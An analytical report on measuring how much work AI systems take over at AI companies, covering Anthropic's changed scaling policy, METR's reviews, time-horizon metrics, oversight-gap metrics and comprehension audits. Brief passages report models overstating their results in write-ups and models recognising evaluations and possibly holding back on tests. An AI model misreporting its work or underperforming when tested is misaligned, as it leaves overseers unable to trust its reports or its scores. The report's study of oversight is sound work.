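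That is good evidence, but much of it can exist only after a company has released the model. METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April, nearly three months after the release of Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The delay did no harm because Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but if it had been above, METR would have found out in much the same way and at about the same time.

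Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it removed nothing. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. In future, METR wants Anthropic to have a say only over confidential details.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

On 24 February 2026, within three weeks of the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy's original version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

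Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it estimates how dangerous its models are overall, given their abilities and its safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public aims rather than hard commitments. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

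One of Anthropic's two arguments for the change is that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. The Opus 4.6 episode supports this, because the prepared tests had stopped being informative. A rule that relied on them would have forced Anthropic either to claim more certainty than it had or to halt over a model that was probably safe.

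The other argument is that if one careful company pauses while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

These arguments are independent, since the argument from competition would apply even if everyone could see exactly when a model crossed the threshold. If a threshold is hard to detect, that is a reason to choose a better one or to act before reaching it, but not to weaken what a company must do once a model crosses it. Anthropic's trouble with Opus 4.6 therefore justifies the move to broader assessments much better than it justifies giving up the promise to pause.

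In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke commitments on which many people had based important decisions, and wrote that flexibility was the new document's basic design principle. A company can at least be embarrassed if it crosses a line it promised to stop at, but one that promises to weigh risks against benefits decides both how large the risk is and whether it is worth taking. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it wants outside bodies to judge such assessments eventually.

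The policy still has thresholds. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the line for automated research, it must have an outside organisation review the full Risk Report if it removes important details from the public version. It must also delay development as needed to contain the risk, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise to delay therefore now also depends on what rival companies are about to build, which is hard to observe too.

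Anthropic also changed the threshold itself. In February 2026 it was asking whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher, and it now asks whether its models could replace all of its researchers. Anthropic said plainly that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". That finding is much more reassuring than the one for Opus 4.6, but only partly because the evidence was better. The new threshold is so demanding that a model can do most of the company's work and still be far from meeting it. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

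### Just under two, or just over?

The test of pace has proved to be the difficult one. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote, in the private version only, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

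METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had by then spent 11 weeks studying the company with far more access than outsiders normally get. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the speed of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year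 earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-defined tasks.

The measurement is too rough for a threshold of 2 to be of much use. If the range stayed as wide as it is now, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.9 before the lower end passed 2. By Anthropic's definition, 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress every year.

Other outsiders can do little to narrow the range because they can't see the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This is a legitimate worry, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that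 Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it too.

Anthropic had to make the decision again in November, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. METR had assessed the model before its release. Such checks are brief compared with the 11-week study. METR (2026) reported in September that its main evidence on the previous version was 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff, plus a few tests that METR ran itself over ten working days. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial advance on tasks whose results can be checked. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These observations date from 23 September, before METR had finished the longer study, and Anthropic published them on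 9 November, four days after that study came out.

Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's other risk decisions but not this one, because METR had just estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. He described the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes".

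He is right that the evidence doesn't show Anthropic to be below the line, but it doesn't show the company to be above it either. Under the policy, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling and it is plausible that automation accounts for much of it. METR's guess that AI is behind about 80% of the acceleration would satisfy the second condition, which requires only plausibility. The first requires Anthropic to observe or expect the doubling, so the company can think it plausible that a doubling has happened and still not have crossed the threshold. If the policy had instead counted the threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could show otherwise, the company would have had to treat it as crossed in August. Anthropic could have chosen that rule in advance, without better measurements.

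Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make such determinations less reliable still. OpenAI found that its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's November review. That finding comes from tests of the model's behaviour, not its research skills. But if a model could hold back on a research test, a low score would no longer rule out that it had the skills being tested.

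### The intern who fails half the time

As well as setting thresholds, OpenAI has announced a milestone. In October 2025 Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal.

Two months later it released figures that seem less impressive. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

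In October, the research group Epoch AI reported an even worse result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The group asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

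All three can be true, partly because there is no agreed standard for intern-level work. An intern who completes nearly half of their half-day assignments without help may well be worth having. An intern is also much less capable than a mid-career engineer, so meeting this goal doesn't mean OpenAI has reached even the lower of its two thresholds.

The tasks also differ. Someone who sets a two-to-four-hour task has usually already decided that it is worth doing and roughly what a good answer would look like. Epoch AI's models had to find a promising idea, test it and notice when it wasn't working. Success at short tasks doesn't lead to success at long ones unless somebody corrects the mistakes along the way. If a project consisted of four such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent working alone would complete all four about 4.5% of the time. With a researcher checking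 each step, the same agent could save a lot of work.

OpenAI's figure also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. As researchers come to trust the agents, they will probably give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate even if the agents are improving. They will also stop assigning the kinds of tasks they learn the agents do badly, which raises it. The rise from 23% to 46% is large enough that the agents have almost certainly improved, but changes in the tasks make it hard to tell by how much.

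Epoch AI's result covers one research problem and two models that were no longer the newest. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but the human method was already in their training data, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Any test of invention stops working once the answer reaches the training data, and then somebody has to find another recent discovery that the next models haven't been trained on.

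Even if an agent completed every task it was given, the figures would not show whether it was running the research. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how often its agents chose the tasks.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI had another threshold in its contract with Microsoft, its largest partner, which would have lost a great deal of money if OpenAI had crossed it. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to the company's technology, but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, using the definition that Ball and Cotra later argued about: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would therefore benefit if its own board decided that the threshold had been met.

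The two companies apparently found that definition too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between them tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a strange proxy for it. A fairly limited model with a billion subscribers could meet the test, while a far more capable one that OpenAI gave away would not. Because a system only had to be capable of generating the profits, someone still had to forecast whether it could.

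Others could also try to use the clause. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, he asked a California court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case that June, before a judge ruled on the question.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also made less depend on the decision, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. But OpenAI would still share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so the panel's decision would have been worth billions of dollars. The panel would have removed the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to apply the same vague definition.

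They will probably never have to apply it, because in April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again so that a declaration of AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments or Microsoft's licence. The payments now continue until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive.

Two companies with excellent lawyers and access to the models thus used dates in place of an event they couldn't define. This worked because they were dividing money, and each could accept a somewhat worse date in return for certainty. Safeguards are harder to schedule this way, because a model may become dangerous well before the safeguards are due.

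## How can a gradual rise in autonomy be tracked?

A company can record each month how much it lets an AI system do, even if it can't name the day the system took charge. This doesn't require an agreed definition of running an organisation, because a trend can be alarming before anyone has settled what counts as running one. The best records so far come from an AI company's own product. METR's tests are better known, but they measure what models can do rather than how much companies let them do. Most of the measures designed for use inside an organisation are still proposals.

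### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions between people and AI agents. Much of the paper concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which works in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, so Anthropic looked at the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then dipped. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the new users brought different work. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

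The dip shows how easily a change in the mix of users can hide a trend. The overall figure could fall as cautious newcomers join, even if every long-standing user gives the agent more freedom each week. A firm that wants to know whether its own staff are giving the agent more freedom would do better to follow the same teams over time.

The rise was also smooth, whereas the length of turns should have jumped with each new model if it had depended only on what the models could do. This suggests that users were slowly letting the agent do things it could already have done. Anthropic calls this unused capability a *deployment overhang*. Its own staff seem to have had one too. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

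A smooth rise is fairly weak evidence for an overhang, since the product improves daily and users may also have tried more ambitious tasks. People also switch to a new model on different days, so a jump in capability could look like a gradual rise. But if the overhang is real, a company can hand over a lot more work to AI without anyone releasing a better model.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

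That is plausible, but the figures are also compatible with less supervision. Suppose the agent's turns last 45 seconds for a beginner and 90 seconds for an experienced user. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns, that is once every 15 minutes of the agent's work. If the experienced user interrupts 9%, that is about once every 17 minutes. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn, but the agent works slightly longer between interruptions. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. About 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

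The people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Some of them may have trusted it from the start, in which case the rise in auto-approval partly reflects who stayed.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can see what its customers' agents do when they use its models. It sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. People were therefore less often involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot, though checking every step of a long job is impractical.

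Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic checked a sample. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

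Even a perfect classifier would cover only one provider's data. Almost half the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one piece of work, and it can't observe agents built on other companies' models. It also can't always tell a real action from a test, so it doesn't know whether the share trades that agents order ever take place. If the furniture maker used Claude to draft its budget, Anthropic might see a spreadsheet being saved, but it wouldn't know whether the managers then debated the budget at length or signed it quickly.

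Later studies have more data but the same problem. One by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code's activity logs with productivity figures from GitHub, the site where many programmers store and review code, so researchers can study what long unsupervised turns produce as well as how long they last. Jellyfish sorts agents by the length of their turns and how much people take part, but doesn't try to define autonomy.

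Anthropic has also rated its own research by how much of each task AI does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. These figures measure AI's role in an organisation more directly than the length of a turn does, but a person can count as a supervisor by approving output they don't understand.

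### What a time horizon measures

METR's *time horizon* measures what a model can do by how long the same work takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

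In a simplified form, an agent with a horizon of *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one. Its 80% time horizon would then be one hour, which is a better guide for anyone who needs the work done reliably.

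A four-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can complete, but the name misleads many people into thinking that the agent can work alone for four hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. When Anthropic published its usage study, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic thinks the two figures together suggest that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, though it warns against comparing the numbers directly.

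A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task. An employee who knows the code would often be quicker, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that employee's work.

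Until late 2025 the measure separated models well. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Difficulties began with the next models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

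METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or over three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. METR had too few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would take.

The estimates also became more sensitive to the analysis. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a constrained version of a contest in AI development.

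On 20 November METR published a new version of the measure, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

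The longer tasks should help METR to tell strong models from very strong ones, but probably not to rank two models released a few weeks apart. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals ordinarily differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, or more than four months of progress at the current pace. The measure is therefore quite a good guide to how fast models are improving, but not to whether a model's horizon has passed a fixed number of hours.

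Doubling the time horizon isn't equally hard at every length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so this affects comparisons with early models more than comparisons between recent ones.

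A long horizon on benchmarks also doesn't mean that an AI system can handle equally long tasks in ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some difference is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark most of them, while a real assignment may depend on a conversation from months earlier. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap that large is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to predict when a company could manage without its staff.

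The time horizon has a more basic limitation for judging who runs an organisation, because it measures a model and not how the organisation uses it. Two furniture makers that use the same model have the same time horizon, even if one uses the model to check spelling and the other lets it set the budget.

### Counting decisions, hours and permissions

To see a difference between those two firms, someone has to measure what happens inside them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, several of which any firm could adapt. Its central idea is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight an organisation's work needs and how much people achieve. Oversight in this sense requires people to understand the work and use that understanding to control it.

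Chan and colleagues distinguish the gap between needed and actual oversight from *oversight capacity*, the ability to oversee if one chooses to. Suppose an AI company runs 200 experiments a week that need careful checking. Its staff could check 150 but check only 120, so the gap is 80. AI agents then double the number of experiments to 400, and better tools let the staff check 300. If the staff use the time they save to start new projects and still check only 120, the gap grows to 280, even though their capacity has doubled. Chan and colleagues focus on changes in the gap because people disagree about how much oversight is enough.

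A survey about high-stakes decisions is the metric that comes closest to measuring real authority. Whenever the company starts a large training run, divides computing power between teams or releases a model, the people involved record what AI contributed. It might have proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant change. They also record how crucial that contribution was and how they oversaw it. A company could add these questions to the approval forms it already uses.

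Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The company also has to decide beforehand which decisions count as high-stakes. An AI system can also influence a decision well before people meet to make it. If it chose in June which experiments to run, people choosing between the results in September may sincerely report that they made the decision themselves.

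Another metric is how researchers spend their time, as recorded by software on their computers. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI-written code would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent on review show how much oversight people attempt. But analysts need to compare those hours with how much the agents produce. If review time doubles while output quadruples, each item gets half as much attention on average. The software also can't distinguish careful reading from having a file open, and it misses any thinking people do away from their computers.

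Spending is easier to measure, and Chan and colleagues suggest tracking *capital share*, which here means spending on computing power as a percentage of all spending on AI research. A rise could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could just as well mean that the same researchers are training a larger model or that chips have become more expensive. Headcount is no clearer, because people may become more valuable while AI still depends on them for a few essential things. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needs hardly anyone.

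A *permission list* sets out what AI systems may do without approval, what they may do with it, and what they may not do at all. Changes to the list can be dated, unlike changes in the other measures, because somebody has to make them. If the furniture maker raises the largest order its AI system can place without approval from £1,000 to £3,000, there should be a record of who did it and when. But the list shows only what the firm allows, and a system with a limit of £3,000 per order can still spend £30,000 by placing ten orders.

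In an interview reported in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra proposed tracking the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A software company could easily collect this figure, and she would rather know it than the share of code that AI writes, which AI companies often announce. Programmers submit changes to a shared codebase for a colleague to check. If AI does both the writing and the checking, hardly any human judgement goes into the change.

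A company can't get this number from separate totals for writing and reviewing. If AI writes 60% of the changes and reviews 60%, it might do both for anywhere from 20% to 60% of them, so the company has to track individual changes. It would also need to weight them somehow, since a corrected spelling mistake and a new rule about what the agents may access both count as one change. A manager could also improve the figure by asking a human to click "approve". Cotra also wants to know how much higher-level authority companies give to AI in practice, which a count of code changes can't measure.

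### Asking people to explain their own work

Bodkin and colleagues object that a company would not know how to act on metrics like those of Chan and colleagues. Nobody has said what capital share or defect rate would be too high. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the staff's understanding instead, and agreeing in advance to stop work if the staff fail.

In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, like students defending a thesis. They need to understand the design, code and methods deeply and know the main findings well. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody in the group understands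 each important part.

If the group fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If nobody understood one piece of work in ten, ten random audits would have a 65% chance of finding at least one such piece, and twenty would have an 88% chance. Audits might also improve how well people understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

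There are signs that understanding is already declining at AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also found that comments were much rarer still on code from accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are only a proxy for understanding, since clean code may need fewer of them, but one would expect this fall if reviewers were struggling to keep up.

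A comprehension audit tests whether anyone can give a reason for the work, while planted errors test whether a reviewer notices a fault. The audit doesn't test whose idea the work was. The furniture maker's managers might study the AI system's summary the night before the audit and explain the budget well without ever having considered a different one. A pass therefore shows that people still know enough to take the decision back, though they may never have tried. A fail is more informative, because people who can't explain a budget can hardly have had much influence over it.

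The pass mark is also a threshold, and auditors will disagree about borderline answers. But a company can run this test whenever it likes. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime at a leading AI company that makes continued development depend on such a test.

### A handover in which nothing jumps

Suppose the furniture maker begins keeping these records. Every six months it makes about 50 major decisions on products, prices, suppliers and budgets. For each, it notes whether the AI system proposed the option, whether the managers changed it, and whether any manager could explain the decision without help a week later. It also keeps a permission list and tracks how much it spends on AI.

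| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions where the AI system proposed the option | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of those proposals adopted without significant change | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of those adopted that no manager could explain | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| AI's share of combined spending on AI and managers | 10% | 13% | 16% | 19% | 22% |
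| Largest order the AI system can place alone | £1,000 | £1,500 | £2,000 | £2,500 | £3,000 |

Each line has an innocent explanation. The managers may be asking the system for more proposals and changing less because the proposals have improved, and managers also forget things. Even at the end, AI accounts for less than a quarter of the spending, and £3,000 is not much for a firm that buys lorryloads of timber.

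The first three lines can be multiplied, because each is a share of the one above. At the start, in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4% of decisions, the AI system made the proposal, nobody changed it and nobody could explain it. Six months later the figure was 9%, then 17%, 28% and 43%. The firm has gone from two such decisions in half a year to about 22, and it is difficult to say what the managers contributed to those 22 beyond signing them.

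The managers could easily miss this if they compared each report only with the previous one. The AI system proposed about 20 of the 50 options at the start, so a ten-point rise in the share adopted unchanged amounts to two decisions, which could well be chance. Over two years the change is obvious. The managers therefore need to compare each report with a fixed starting point, preferably from before the firm relied on the system, since a manager who joined in the second year would think that year's figures were normal. The records also have to cover the same decisions, because the managers couldn't multiply the figures if one department counted proposals and another tested understanding on a different sample.

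The directors can use the records to see which decisions they no longer understand, so they can at least argue about whether those are the ones that matter. The 43% figure is not a natural threshold, because the managers might reasonably not care if the 22 decisions were about packaging.

### Who should see the figures

The furniture maker's directors can use such records without showing them to anyone. AI companies are different because a handover there could affect people who aren't on the board. Cotra worries that a company could keep its best models to itself and release products only slightly better than its competitors'. Outsiders who relied on product launches would then not know how far ahead it was. She wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, instead of whenever they release a model. She would also like the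 figures on AI-written and AI-reviewed code, and reports of internal incidents in which models misbehaved.

Companies object to publishing the figures mainly because rivals would read them too. Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys about productivity harmless enough to publish, but consider information about AI's part in high-stakes decisions highly sensitive because it could reveal strategy. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's study, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

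Companies could get round the objection by reporting to an outside organisation that publishes only an industry average. Cotra doubts that this would keep anyone anonymous, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess. The arrangement is also meant to tell the public more than it tells rivals, but rivals would learn more from the average because each knows its own figure. If three companies report and the published average is 50%, a company whose own figure is 30% can work out that the other two average 60%.

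A government body could collect the figures in confidence, much as a central bank collects information from commercial banks. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop such a system and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. The measures they suggest for it include capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research.

Cotra sees the appeal of reporting only to governments but prefers publication. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, so she thinks interpreting them requires open scientific debate. A small agency with too few technical staff might interpret the evidence too slowly, and the public might not believe its warnings. She asks how governments could have taken the necessary measures against COVID-19 if no one else had been able to see the epidemiological data.

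The history of the time horizon supports her argument. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could find weaknesses in the measure that METR's staff hadn't dealt with. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's redacted evidence in the same way. Even a truthful public summary can leave the wrong impression. Brinsa notes METR's suggestion that Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing its speed-up as roughly two instead of below two.

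Companies have better reason to keep some information confidential than others. A rival that learned how a company divides its computing power between projects might copy the promising ones. It would gain much less from learning that 35% of the company's code changes had no human author or reviewer, or that agents are allowed to start small experiments without asking. Companies could publish information of the second kind without naming projects, and give the details to a body that is required to keep them secret.

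Speed is the strongest reason to have such a body as well. If companies published quarterly figures two months after the quarter ended, the figures would describe events from three and a half months earlier on average. In that time, at the current pace, the length of task the best models can complete would almost double. A government body could receive the raw numbers every week, because nobody would have to clear them for publication first.

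## Does an unclear threshold make early preparation more urgent?

Even with weekly figures, a board or a government would still have to decide whether a rise from 28% to 43% calls for new safeguards. Many people conclude that preparation should begin before anyone faces that decision. They are often right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Not knowing when safeguards will be needed is a good reason to make small, inexpensive preparations, but a much weaker reason to make large, expensive ones.

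### From Collingridge to the evidence dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can still change the technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote this passage and show that later writers have cited the dilemma far more often than they have engaged with his proposals for dealing with it.

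Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct, not early regulation of everything. He advised keeping several technical options open and favouring those with a low *control cost*, his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He also preferred technologies in which people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and in which the mistake makes little difference to the final result. He was in effect asking for a short detection delay and a short response time, which together make up the time it takes to discover and fix a mistake. A gradual handover to an AI system does badly by this standard, because managers discover it late and may by then have lost the skills to reverse it.

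The dilemma has proved less disabling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up, but regulation did catch up. With nuclear power and civil aviation, nobody could calculate every way a disaster might happen, so engineers built in several layers of protection. That worked partly because technically competent organisations ran a fairly small number of facilities, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. The article places AI among the harder cases, in which a single name covers many activities with different risks. The leading AI companies resemble nuclear operators in being few and technically competent, but furniture makers that use AI do not, and there is no agreement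 about strict control of either group.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, concerns a different obstacle, which is that people wait for permission to act. Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing. When students were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence until it had arrived, though there would be many signs whose meaning people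 could always dispute.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. However, Yudkowsky chose these examples because they are striking, and he accepts that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away.

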